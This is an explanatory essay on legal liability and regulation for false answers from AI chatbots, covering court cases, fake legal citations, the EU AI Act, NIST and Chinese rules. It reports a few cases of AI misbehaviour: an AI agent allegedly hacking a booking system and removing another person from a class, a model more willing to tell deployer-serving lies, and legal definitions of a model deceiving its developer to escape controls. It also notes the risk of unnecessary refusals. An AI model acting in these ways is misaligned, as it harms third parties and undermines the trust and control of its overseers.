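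They are content that some uses of AI, such as automated lawyers and doctors, may then become unprofitable. They also estimate that Google could produce 16,000 false summaries a second, based on an error rate of about 10% and 5 trillion searches a year. This assumes every search produces a summary, so the true number must be lower, but it would still be large.

The argument about incentives is sound, but courts don't need agency law to act on it. Rivers held Air Canada responsible simply because the chatbot was part of its website. Agency law also wouldn't make every promise binding. A shop assistant who offers a customer a million dollars over a faulty toaster doesn't bind the shop, because no reasonable customer would think the assistant had authority to make that offer. Liang would probably have lost for the same reason.

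It is also unclear who the deployer is when a consumer gives the instructions. Axios describes an Australian who asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class. If the user counts as the deployer, Schneier and Sanders's rule could make him liable for something he did not request and could not have prevented.

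The developer is often better placed to prevent a falsehood. An airline can choose the documents its chatbot uses and restrict the subjects it covers, but it can't retrain the underlying model to abstain more. The airline could negotiate a contract that requires the developer to compensate it, though a small business will have little bargaining power. Courts can also use agency law against the supplier. In *Mobley v. Workday*, an American case about software for screening job applicants, the court let discrimination claims proceed on the theory that the supplier had acted as the employers' agent, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II*.

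A non-binding guide from Japan's economy ministry (METI), *ＡＩ利活用における民事責任の解釈適用に関する手引き* (2026), bases civil liability on whether the AI supports a human decision, with a person expected to check the output, or replaces that decision. A business using a supporting tool must take as much care as it would without AI. The developer is rarely liable to outsiders as long as it has explained the tool's limits and, where users can't easily detect a risk, designed some protection against it.

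METI cites a case in which a driver followed a navigation system down a narrow road and scratched the car on overhanging trees. In 2018 a court in Fukushima rejected the driver's claim against the manufacturers, because a driver can see the road and must judge whether it is safe.

METI compares AI that replaces a human decision with a cash machine. No employee approves each withdrawal, so Japanese courts ask whether the bank took care in setting up and managing the whole system. Similarly, a business that lets a chatbot answer customers directly would have to show that it had built a safe process around the chatbot. This seems right for health advice, since a patient asking about a dose can't see the danger the way a driver can see a tree.

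### One false dose

Suppose that in January 2027 a pharmacy in an EU country launches a chatbot on its website under its own name, built on another company's language model. A customer asks how many of her painkillers she can take in a day. The leaflet in the box gives a maximum of four, but the chatbot answers eight. She takes eight a day, spends three days in hospital, loses €1,800 in wages, and pays €600 in medical costs.

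In a negligence claim against the pharmacy, she could easily establish a duty of care and a false statement. The pharmacy would have trouble showing it had been careful, because it knew that wrong doses are dangerous and could have passed every such question to a pharmacist. It would probably argue that she should have read the leaflet. Rivers's reasoning about checking one part of a website against another doesn't quite answer that argument, because the leaflet came with the medicine. A court might well find that trusting a pharmacy was reasonable but reduce her damages. She would also need medical evidence that the extra tablets caused her illness.

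A negligence claim against the developer would be harder. She would have to identify something it should have done differently, and the developer might show that it had told the pharmacy not to use the model for doses without a human check.

Under the new directive, she wouldn't have to prove that anyone was careless. The pharmacy would count as a manufacturer because it presented the chatbot as its own. The developer would also be liable if a defect in its model made the chatbot defective, unless it could prove that the fault lay in the pharmacy's design or instructions. If both were liable, she could recover the full €2,400 from either, plus compensation for pain where national law allows it, and the companies would have to divide the cost between themselves. Terms of use that excluded liability would not affect her claim, but a court could reduce her compensation if she had been careless.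 Both companies would surely argue that the dose was only information, and if they won that argument, she could only claim for negligence.

Suppose another customer gets the same false answer and spends €12 on extra tablets, but reads the leaflet before taking any. He has suffered no injury, so he can't claim under the directive. He could bring a claim like Moffatt's for the €12, but it would hardly be worth his time.

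Either customer would first have to prove what the chatbot had answered, and asking it again might produce the right dose instead. Moffatt had kept a screenshot. Without one, the injured customer would need the pharmacy's records, which a court could order the pharmacy to disclose only if she had other evidence that made her claim plausible, such as a message to a friend about the advice.

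## What must professionals check before they pass an answer on?

Judges have repeatedly dealt with one kind of confident falsehood, the citation of a nonexistent case in a legal brief. Citations have such a regular form that a model can easily produce one for a case that doesn't exist. Courts hold the person who filed such a brief responsible, whichever company built the model, but they have only begun to decide when a company must pay for its chatbot's errors.

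### From Mata to Ayinde

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal-injury claim against an airline, two New York lawyers filed a brief citing opinions that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had answered yes. According to Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), compiled by a company that sells legal data, Judge Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly on 22 June 2023. He also made them write to their client and to the six judges falsely named as authors. Lawyers who present a filing to a US federal court certify that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law. Castel found bad faith because the lawyers had avoided learning the truth and then misled him.

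The fullest statement of the duty is in *Frederick Ayinde, R (on the application of) v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), a judgment of England's High Court of Justice. Lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against an authoritative source, such as the National Archives' free database of judgments, before advising a client or addressing a court. The same duty applies to lawyers who rely on somebody else's research. The judges didn't think that asking the tool not to answer if unsure, as a tax tribunal had suggested, would materially reduce the risk. The experiments with stated penalties described earlier suggest they were right.

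In the Ayinde case, a trainee barrister cited five non-existent cases in a claim for temporary housing. One carried the reference number of a real case about a charity's business rates. When the council's solicitor couldn't find the cases, the trainee's side replied that the citations were "cosmetic errors". A judge ordered the trainee and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each. She denied using AI, and the High Court, which later reviewed her conduct, never established that she had. It reasoned that she had either cited fake cases deliberately or lied about using AI, so there were grounds for contempt proceedings either way. It decided not to start proceedings, partly because she was so junior, and referred her and the supervising solicitor to their regulators.

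In the other case, a claim for £89.4 million, 18 of the 45 citations were to cases that didn't exist. The client had done the research, partly with AI, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking it. One invented decision was attributed to the judge considering the application. The High Court accepted that the solicitor hadn't meant to deceive anyone, but referred him to his regulator too.

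### The gravest sanctions of 2026

| Case or tribunal | Duty breached | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| *Whiting v. City of Athens*, US appeals court, March | To cite real cases and answer the court's questions about them | $15,000 for each of two lawyers, plus the other side's appeal fees and double costs |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, Oregon, total fixed in March | To verify citations and properly correct false ones | $110,204 across two lawyers; claims dismissed for good |
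| *Lnu v. Blanche*, US appeals court, June | To vet citations and be honest about using AI | $2,500 each and six months' suspension from that court |
| *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, Mississippi, June | To verify or review what one files | Two lawyers barred for two years and fined; two more disqualified from the case and fined |
| Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal, England, September | To verify submissions to a regulator and a tribunal | Removal from the register of foreign lawyers |
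| Supreme Court of Ohio, November | To rely on existing law and obey court orders | Indefinite suspension |

Several of these penalties were for dishonesty as much as carelessness. In *Lnu*, one lawyer told the judges three times that AI "was not used" before conceding that it was possible. The Board of Immigration Appeals extended his suspension to the immigration courts in *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi* (2026). The Ohio lawyer, ordered to produce four missing cases, sent 1,395 pages that didn't include them, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026). Her suspension also covered her neglect of other clients, two of whom had won a $625,000 malpractice judgment against her, so it can't be read as the penalty for invented citations alone.

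The ban in the English case was also based on the lawyer's conviction for knowingly employing someone who had no right to work. But the tribunal said that either ground would have been enough, as Dino (2026) reports in *UK tribunal bans foreign lawyer over AI-generated false case citations*. After the regulator spotted the false citations in his defence, the lawyer used AI to write an email explaining them, and that email contained more false citations.

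Something similar happened in Nevada, where an anti-pornography group's lawyers and a local colleague were suing several brothels. According to the judge's account, which Masnick quotes in Techdirt, the other side pointed out invented citations, and the group's lawyers dismissed this as quibbling. They eventually filed an amended motion, which Techdirt's headline describes as having "more fake cases". The passages Masnick quotes identify one case that doesn't exist and one real case that doesn't address the point, and the motion depended heavily on both. The judge ordered the group and the local lawyer's firm to pay the other side's legal fees.

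Opponents caught the fakes in *Mata*, *Ayinde* and Nevada, and one could hope for the same in the other disputes here, except the English disciplinary case and *Lnu*. *Withers* shows how that safeguard can fail. Lawyers on both sides of a dispute over legal fees had used AI and cited hallucinated cases, and their local colleagues hadn't reviewed the filings. The judge removed all four lawyers. If neither side reads the cases it cites, it probably won't read the other's carefully either, which leaves only the court to check them.

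### What Charlotin's database counts

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, has collected such decisions since April 2025. The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* put his total at 129 in spring 2025, and *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) put it at 2,334 by 23 November 2026. Some of the increase came from older decisions he found after he started.

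The United States accounted for 1,492 of the 2,184 entries on 10 October 2026. Vaquill counted 885 of those US entries (59%) as concerning people representing themselves and 587 (39%) as involving a lawyer. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) attributes 64% of 100 British entries to people representing themselves and 18% to lawyers. Neither set of figures shows who makes more mistakes, since nobody knows how many filings each group writes with AI.

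Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes only decisions that discuss the use of AI in more than a passing reference. The database therefore leaves out every fake that nobody noticed or that a judge ignored. It also includes some cases in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed. Only 116 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers record a professional sanction. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered".

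### A duty that is easy to state

A case citation is unusually easy to check, because a search of a public database usually shows within minutes whether a court decided the case. A brief also names a person who is responsible for it and must answer to a judge who can impose a fine. The judge doesn't need to know which model wrote the citation, or even whether a model did, and the courts in *Whiting* and *Ayinde* never decided that question.

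People without legal training may not know where to check whether a case is real. The High Court recalls a taxpayer who in 2023 cited nine invented decisions that she had got from "a friend in a solicitor's office". She had never heard of the free websites that publish real decisions, and she asked how the tribunal could be confident that the tax authority's cases were genuine.

Professionals need to check what a cited case says as well as whether it exists. In *United States v. Farris*, a lawyer's AI-drafted briefs cited only real cases but contained three invented quotations and misstated what two of the cases had decided. Stanford HAI suggested in earlier work that a real source that doesn't support the claim may be even more pernicious than an invented one. A 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), found that specialised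 research tools made errors in 17% to 33% of answers. ChatGPT invented police testimony in a New Mexico murder appeal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. Someone would have to read the trial record to catch that error.

People misdescribe real cases even without AI. The *Ayinde* judgment gives the fine in *Mata* as $5,000 each for the two lawyers and their firm, but they owed $5,000 in total.

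### A consultant's report and a doctor's note

Deloitte Australia wrote a report costing about A$440,000 for Australia's employment department, which published it in 2025. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited a colleague with a book she had never written. The report also contained other invented references and an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of a GPT-4o model, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said the recommendations hadn't changed.

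The consultants could have looked up those references as easily as a lawyer looks up a case. Checking a summary of interviews or an estimate of how often a system fails would have been much harder, because it can mean repeating the work. The client often can't do this, because it hired consultants for expertise it lacked. There was no opposing side with a reason to read the footnotes, and Rudge caught the error because he knew the field. The penalty came through a contract and fell on the firm rather than on a named, licensed person.

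In medicine, a named, licensed professional signs the record but may have no source to check it against. In October 2024, the Associated Press reported on a tool from the company Nabla that turned recordings of consultations into notes. It was built on Whisper, an OpenAI speech-recognition model that sometimes inserts sentences nobody spoke. Nabla expected doctors to review and approve each note but erased the original recording, citing data safety. A doctor who had forgotten whether a patient mentioned an allergy therefore could not check the recording. The report described this risk and did not identify a patient known to have been injured.

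A doctor's signature on an AI-written note shows that the doctor accepted it, but not that anyone compared it with what the patient said. Requiring doctors to verify these notes is only fair if they have access to the evidence, so a hospital that wants them to take responsibility should keep the recordings at least until they have signed.

### Have sanctions reduced the problem?

Early fines evidently didn't stop lawyers from filing false citations. American entries involving a lawyer rose from 14 in 2024, the year after *Mata*, to 207 in 2025 and 361 by mid-October 2026. Pfefferkorn notes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the problem persisted despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses. One lawyer fined in Colorado in 2025 was fined again in 2026 for another false citation. The blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (November 2026) quoted a Guardian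 report that a senior English prosecutor had cited an imaginary case, apparently taken from an AI answer in a web search.

Recorded cases fell during 2026, but the real fall is probably smaller than the figures suggest. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. The database grew by 150 entries between 10 October and 23 November, when it held only 117 for the whole fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions must have belonged to earlier periods. More cases will presumably be added for recent months. Decisions also lag behind the filings they concern, sometimes by a year.

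Even if the fall is real, sanctions may have contributed little to it. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools. Lee had expected better technology to end the problem by now, and says he was wrong. One could test the effect of sanctions by comparing lawyers, who can lose their licences, with people representing themselves. If fear of discipline is contributing, entries involving lawyers should fall faster.

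The typical fine gives a lawyer only a modest financial reason to check. Suppose checking a brief takes two hours that the lawyer could have billed at $300 each. Among American entries that involve a lawyer and record a sum, the median is $3,000. At that amount, checking is financially worthwhile only if the chance of being caught with a fake is above 20%. At $110,204, the total in *Couvrette*, the threshold is about 0.5%. The judges in *Whiting* wrote that "smaller fines have plainly been inadequate". Suspension is a stronger threat, but courts have often reserved it for lawyers who also lied, so it may do more to encourage lawyers to admit their mistakes than to read carefully.

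### Does checking everything defeat the purpose?

Langham (2026), writing for the Maryland State Bar Association, tells lawyers to treat AI text like a draft from a first-day clerk and audit every line. This can still save time on a brief. Suppose a lawyer needs 12 hours to research and write one without AI. If a model drafts it in minutes, the lawyer can spend five hours reading 20 cited cases at 15 minutes each, spend another two checking the facts and arguments, and still save about five hours.

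The same rule would make some other tools pointless. If a doctor can write up a 15-minute consultation in five minutes, listening to the whole recording to check an AI-written note takes three times as long as writing the note. Doctors under pressure would probably sign unread notes instead, and the rule would mainly determine whom to blame for errors. It would be more realistic to require a check of entries where an error could do serious harm, such as doses, allergies and statements that a symptom was absent, and to accept some risk in the rest.

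Lawyers also have a fair complaint about being blamed. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* describes a lawyer for the insurer State Farm who believed that her legal AI platform was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and that it checked citations itself. It wasn't connected, and non-existent cases appeared across eight filings. The lawyer in *Farris* had used a product made for legal research. The judges warned that the risk remains even with tools from "trusted legal technology providers", and refused to pay him for the appeal.

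The lawyer should still bear the duty to the court, because the lawyer chose the tool and the judge can question only the lawyer. But the penalties above cost the developers nothing, although they are better placed to stop the crudest errors. Software can look up every citation in a draft before a lawyer sees it. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools that the Free Law Project, a non-profit, already offers for checking AI's work against court records. Leaving that search to thousands of separate lawyers is wasteful. It is much more reasonable to ask the lawyer who signs to decide whether a real case supports the argument, because that takes legal judgement.

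## What must developers and deployers do before harm occurs?

Courts and disciplinary tribunals act after somebody has relied on a falsehood or filed one, while preventive rules apply earlier. These rules differ in what triggers the duty, what the developer or deployer must then do, and who checks compliance. Most depend on what a system is for, and hardly any require a particular answer to be true.

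### NIST's voluntary checklist

Some of the most detailed official advice on confident falsehoods is not binding. In July 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued the Generative AI Profile as part of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024). The profile lists 12 risks, including confabulation. NIST's definition of confabulation is broader than "confident falsehood" because it includes confidently presented false content, output that departs from the prompt, and output that contradicts something the model wrote earlier in the same context.

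The profile suggests actions for each risk. Before launch, an organisation should set a minimum standard of performance and use it to decide whether to deploy the system. It should check the sources and citations in the system's answers, avoid drawing conclusions from narrow or anecdotal tests, and test the system in real conditions. After launch, it should keep checking citations, record reported errors and near-misses, and retrain or retire a model that performs outside the limits. The profile lists two other useful steps under different risks: comparing answers with known facts and deciding which questions the system should refuse.

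A company selling an assistant for building managers could follow this advice fairly cheaply. It could ask the assistant for the load limits of 500 elevators whose plates the company has photographed, decide beforehand how many wrong answers would stop the launch, and log every mistake that users later report.

NIST lets each organisation decide what error rate to tolerate, though, so a company could accept one wrong limit in ten, or one in ten thousand, and still follow the advice. Nobody outside the company has to check, although NIST recommends independent evaluations in proportion to the risk. A customer can make the advice binding by writing it into a contract.

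The profile's parent document, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), is under revision. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, a word the profile also uses for false content that people spread without meaning to deceive. The advice about testing and logging would still apply if the wording changed.

### How the EU sorts systems by use

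The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is binding. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes its four tiers of minimal, limited, high and unacceptable risk, with heavier duties for higher tiers. The same language model can fall into different tiers in different products. The high-risk list on artificialintelligenceact.eu includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, set prices for life and health insurance, or evaluate eligibility for essential public benefits on an authority's behalf. According to *Recital 58* on the same site, people who apply for such benefits typically depend on them and are vulnerable in relation to the authority.

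The European Commission's *Article 15* imposes the accuracy duty only on high-risk systems. The provider must design the system to reach and maintain "an appropriate level of accuracy" throughout its life, and must declare that level and the metrics used in the instructions for use. Under the European Commission's *Recital 74*, the appropriate level depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art, so there is no fixed percentage, and a single false answer does not necessarily breach the duty.

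A declared accuracy figure may also be less informative than it looks. In the earlier example, one set of answers produced five different rates, so "98% accurate" means little until the provider explains whether refusals count and whether the remaining 2% are wrong opening hours or wrong doses. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks, but for now providers largely choose their own metric.

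High-risk systems also need risk management, logs and human oversight, and deployers must follow the instructions and monitor the system's performance. But most high-risk systems don't need an outside inspection before launch. Recital 43 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) indicates that, among the uses on the high-risk list, only biometric systems can currently require an outside assessor. A company that sells a credit-scoring system assesses the system itself, and national authorities may investigate later.

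That regulation, which took effect in July 2026, also postponed the high-risk duties. They should have applied from 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The dates are now:

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark AI-generated content, for systems already on the market before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
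| Accuracy and other high-risk duties for listed uses, such as benefits and credit | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| The same duties for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Only the duties in the first two rows apply to an ordinary chatbot. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian communications regulator, confirms that the amendments did not postpone the first duty. Both duties require disclosing to people, or to software, that a machine produced the text, which does not make the text more likely to be true. General notices of this kind did little to change behaviour in the experiments described earlier.

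The developer of a general-purpose model has had further duties since August 2025. It must document the model's capabilities and limits for companies that build on it. If the model is powerful enough to pose a "systemic risk", the developer must also evaluate that risk, reduce it and report serious incidents. An airline can use the documentation to decide whether a model is fit to explain refunds, but passengers have no right to see it.

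The amendments also give the EU's AI Office stronger powers over the systems it supervises. The office can order a company to provide access to a system and explain it, inspect the company's premises, and impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day the company fails to comply. It could use these powers to uncover a badly tested chatbot, but it can't use them to require accuracy where the law requires only disclosure.

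### China's duty of effort

China's Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to any provider that offers such a service to the public in mainland China, whatever subjects the service covers. A draft from April 2023 had required generated content to be "true and accurate", a standard that no developer of a general chatbot could have met. The final version instead requires providers to take effective measures, suited to the type of service, to make output more accurate and reliable. The Hangzhou court also treated the duty as one of effort rather than guaranteed accuracy when it rejected Liang's claim over the imaginary campus.

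Providers whose services could influence public opinion must also carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. Unlike the European text, the technical standard for these assessments, first issued in 2024, sets a numerical threshold. At least 90% of the outputs must be acceptable in a random sample of at least 1,000 test questions. The questions cover 31 kinds of risk, many of them political. But the standard treats inaccuracy as a risk mainly in sensitive services such as medical information and counselling, so a model could pass even if it invented most of the birthdays it gave.

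### Do incident-reporting laws reach ordinary falsehoods?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline. Neither law seems to cover ordinary confident falsehoods.

In California, the term covers death or injury caused by tampering with or stealing a model's weights, or by losing control of the model. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk" and cases where a model deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that increases such a risk. A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack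 or serious crime without meaningful supervision, or evaded control. New York's lawmakers revised their act along similar lines.

A chatbot that recommends a fatal dose to one patient does none of these things. The law wouldn't apply even if 60 patients died after separate conversations. It presumably wouldn't have covered the false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police either.

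The EU's definition of a serious incident is much wider than California's, since one death or one case of serious harm to health is enough. Under EU rules, a developer of a model with systemic risk may have to report a death caused by a falsehood that it would not have to report in California. However, the developer can only report a death it knows about, and the family may never find out that a chatbot was involved.

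| Rule | What triggers it | What it requires | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's profile | A decision to adopt it | Limits, tests and error logs | The organisation, or a customer under contract |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | A listed use or regulated product | Appropriate and declared accuracy | Often the provider first, then authorities |
| AI Act, chatbots | Contact with people | Disclosure and marking | National authorities or the AI Office |
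| China's Interim Measures | A service for the public | Effective measures to improve accuracy | The Cyberspace Administration and other agencies |
| California and New York | An incident linked to extreme harm | A report to the state | State officials |

### The developers' own rules

The most direct rules about when a model should answer come from the companies that develop the models. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, ranks the possible outcomes of a factual question from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer.

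The ranking rejects binary grading, but it doesn't settle how sure a model should be before it answers. Suppose the five outcomes are worth 1, 0.6, 0, −0.2 and −3 points, and the answer has probability p of being right. A hedged answer beats silence when

0.6p − 0.2(1 − p) > 0, so p > 25%

and a confident answer beats a hedged one when

p − 3(1 − p) > 0.6p − 0.2(1 − p), so p > 87.5%

The model should therefore decline to answer when it is less than 25% sure, hedge between 25% and 87.5%, and answer plainly above that. If the penalty for a confident error drops from 3 points to 0.3, the order of the outcomes stays the same, but the model should now answer without hedging whenever it is more than about 23% sure. Both policies fit the ranking, but only the first would be acceptable for a question about load limits. The Model Spec calls for more caution where an error could have serious consequences,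 but it doesn't state a threshold.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026 and used in their training, addresses confident falsehoods through rules about honesty. Under these rules, Claude should sincerely assert only what it believes to be true, avoid even white lies, and convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. The rule about confidence covers the invented birthdays described earlier, but an "honest mistake", which the model repeats on every run, might comply with all of these rules.

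The evidence that models follow such rules is mixed. OpenAI first published its ranking in May 2024. Its o4-mini model, released almost a year later, still guessed at nearly every SimpleQA question. GPT-5-mini, released in August 2025, declined most of them, as the ranking would recommend. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 is more willing than its predecessor to tell low-harm lies for a deployer, which is hard to reconcile with a rule against white lies.

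SpecEval, a broader 2025 audit by Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues, tested 16 models against their developers' published rules and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. The audit used language models as judges. The rules covered much more than honesty, so the figure isn't a rate of confident falsehoods.

These results measure behaviour but don't show how the documents contributed to it. A developer could find out by training two otherwise identical copies of a model, one with the passages on uncertainty and one without, and comparing how often each guesses. For now, a company can also rewrite its rules whenever it likes, and it usually checks its own compliance. Publishing the rules still helps because outsiders can hold the company to them. It might even help a claimant like Mark Walters show what a careful developer would have done.

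### A legal duty to tell the truth

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell would put a version of these promises into law. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024), they looked for such a duty in European law and found only limited ones in particular sectors. The AI Act, online platform rules and product-liability rules each cover part of the problem, but none deals with the gradual harm of careless speech.

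They therefore propose a new duty on providers of both specialised and general-purpose models, modelled on the duties of scientists, teachers, archivists and librarians. Society relies on these people for knowledge and expects more of them than of a person chatting in a bar. The proposal also draws on a 2013 case about Google's autocomplete, which had linked a businessman's name with fraud. Germany's highest civil court held that Google could be liable for suggestions its own software had produced. Under the proposed duty, providers would have to reduce careless speech and align their models with the truth through open, democratic processes.

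In the United States, a developer would object that the duty violates freedom of speech. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that the government couldn't punish a man merely for lying about having won a military medal. Falsehoods lose protection more easily when they cause a recognised kind of harm, as in fraud or defamation. Courts haven't settled whether a model's output is protected speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to decide at an early stage of a case that a chatbot's output was protected. The objection is strong against a law that forbids false sentences but weaker against one that requires a provider to test its product and fix known errors, because such a law regulates how a company builds a product rather than what it may say.

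A harder objection concerns who decides what is true. China's technical standard counts content as inaccurate if it seriously conflicts with scientific common sense or "mainstream" understanding, and a government can define "mainstream" to suit its own purposes. Democracies face the same risk. On the day the White House told NIST to drop references to misinformation, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Wachter and colleagues rely on democratic processes to prevent abuse, but majorities can be wrong about facts, and a new majority could change the official answer.

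A narrower duty, limited to facts that can be checked against records, would avoid most of this trouble. People of any politics can look up the date of an election, the dose on a leaflet or whether a court case exists. A regulator could test models on such questions and require improvement without ruling on contested ones, such as the causes of inflation. But this duty would miss much of the slow damage to shared knowledge that worried Wachter and colleagues.

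Any duty of truth could also make providers too cautious, so a regulator would have to measure unnecessary refusals as well.

### Dividing the work between companies

Even a clear duty can fail if several companies each assume another is carrying it out. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 studies and 12 regulatory and standards documents on accountability for language models. It found that writers often call for human oversight without specifying who reviews what, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule the system.

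Their August 2026 framework distinguishes providers of the model, integrators who build an application around it, deployers who put the application into use, and overseers. It divides the responsibilities of these groups into four layers: provenance, application logic, human oversight, and governance and redress. All four layers include records, clear roles and continuous monitoring.

One of their examples shows how a technical setting becomes somebody's responsibility. A program samples ten answers to a clinical question and groups them by meaning, which gives groups of seven, two and one. The spread is

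−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80

or 73% of the maximum for three groups, which suggests that the model is unsure. The program also compares the answer with a medical guideline and finds support for three of its four claims, a score of 0.75. If the deployment requires 0.85, the answer goes to a person for review. At a threshold of 0.70, it would have gone straight to the user. Chaturvedi and colleagues therefore treat the choice of threshold as a decision about accountability, and want a record of the reasons for it in the application layer.

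The framework combines other people's work, and nobody has yet shown that organisations using it cause less harm. It also gives 2 August 2026 as the date the EU's high-risk duties began to apply, but the July amendments had already changed that date. A deployer could still use it to find tasks that nobody has taken on.

### Insurers as private regulators

Insurers can require precautions that the law does not, or refuse to cover the risk. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators to let them offer policies that exclude AI-related liabilities. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at the time. Since January 2026, American insurers have also been able to add standard generative-AI exclusions, drafted by the data company Verisk, to ordinary business-liability policies. Because these exclusions are optional,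 a deployer has to check whether its own policy includes them.

Insurers worry more about many chatbots giving the same bad answer than about a single bad answer. Suppose 10,000 businesses use chatbots, and each has a 1% chance per year of a €50,000 loss. If the losses are independent, an insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, or €5 million, and the actual total will seldom be far from that. If all the chatbots run on one model and fail together, there is a 1% chance each year of 10,000 claims, or €500 million. The average annual loss is still €5 million, but a single €500 million loss could ruin the insurer.

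If a deployer's insurance excludes losses caused by AI, the deployer has a reason to be careful because it will bear those losses itself. But the exclusion can also leave an injured customer with a judgment against a small company that can't pay. Insurance written specifically for AI may prevent more harm. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that can pay for losses when a model performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. This gives the insurer a financial reason to test the model. But a model that had always performed poorly would not trigger a payout, so an honest initial assessment is very important.

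### One model, two jobs

Suppose a company in an EU country uses a language model for a trivia app, and a city uses the same model to advise residents about benefits. The app gives the wrong year for a film, and a player loses a point. The city's system tells a woman that she can apply for a €600 heating grant until 30 April. The real deadline is 31 March, and she misses it.

The two deployers should set very different thresholds for answering. If a wrong trivia answer does a quarter as much harm as a right one does good, L is 0.25 and the model should answer when it is more than 20% sure. For the grant, suppose a right answer saves a resident a phone call worth €10. A wrong deadline costs a resident €600 unless they discover the mistake in time, as three quarters do, so the average loss is €150. L is then 15 and the threshold is about 94%. The city could state that penalty in the model's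 instructions, as in the open rubrics described earlier, but retrieving deadlines from the official page would be safer.

The law distinguishes the two less sharply than these numbers do. Under the AI Act, much depends on what exactly the city's adviser does:

| | Trivia app | Adviser that suggests benefits | Adviser that assesses eligibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell users that it is AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
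| Reach and declare an appropriate accuracy | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Provide for human oversight | No | Probably not | Yes |

The European Commission's *Essential Services* explains that a system that decides whether to grant, reduce or reclaim a benefit is high-risk because it can greatly affect someone's livelihood. In another Commission example, a system that uses anonymised data to match people with suitable support and pre-fill their applications falls outside the category because it doesn't evaluate anyone's eligibility. The Commission's guidelines were still a draft when McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* summarised them, so the boundary may change.

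The distinction makes sense for a list of suggestions but fits the missed deadline poorly. The woman loses €600, just as she would if an official had refused her, but she has no refusal to appeal. The new product-liability rules won't help either, because her loss is purely financial, and the GDPR's accuracy principle protects her only if the falsehood is about her.

If the city puts the adviser that assesses eligibility into service in November 2027, it has until August 2030 to comply with the accuracy duty, unless it significantly changes the design in the meantime. If it waits until mid-December 2027, the duty applies from the first day.

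The city doesn't have to wait for any of these dates. It could follow NIST's advice by testing the adviser against the city's current rules and setting separate limits on wrong deadlines and wrong office hours. Using the four roles in Chaturvedi and colleagues' framework, it could make the developer responsible for documenting the model, the integrator for keeping the official rules in the context, and a named clerk for checking any answer that tells a resident not to apply. Its redress rules could let anyone who got a wrong date from the adviser apply late. For the trivia app, a button for reporting mistakes would probably be enough.
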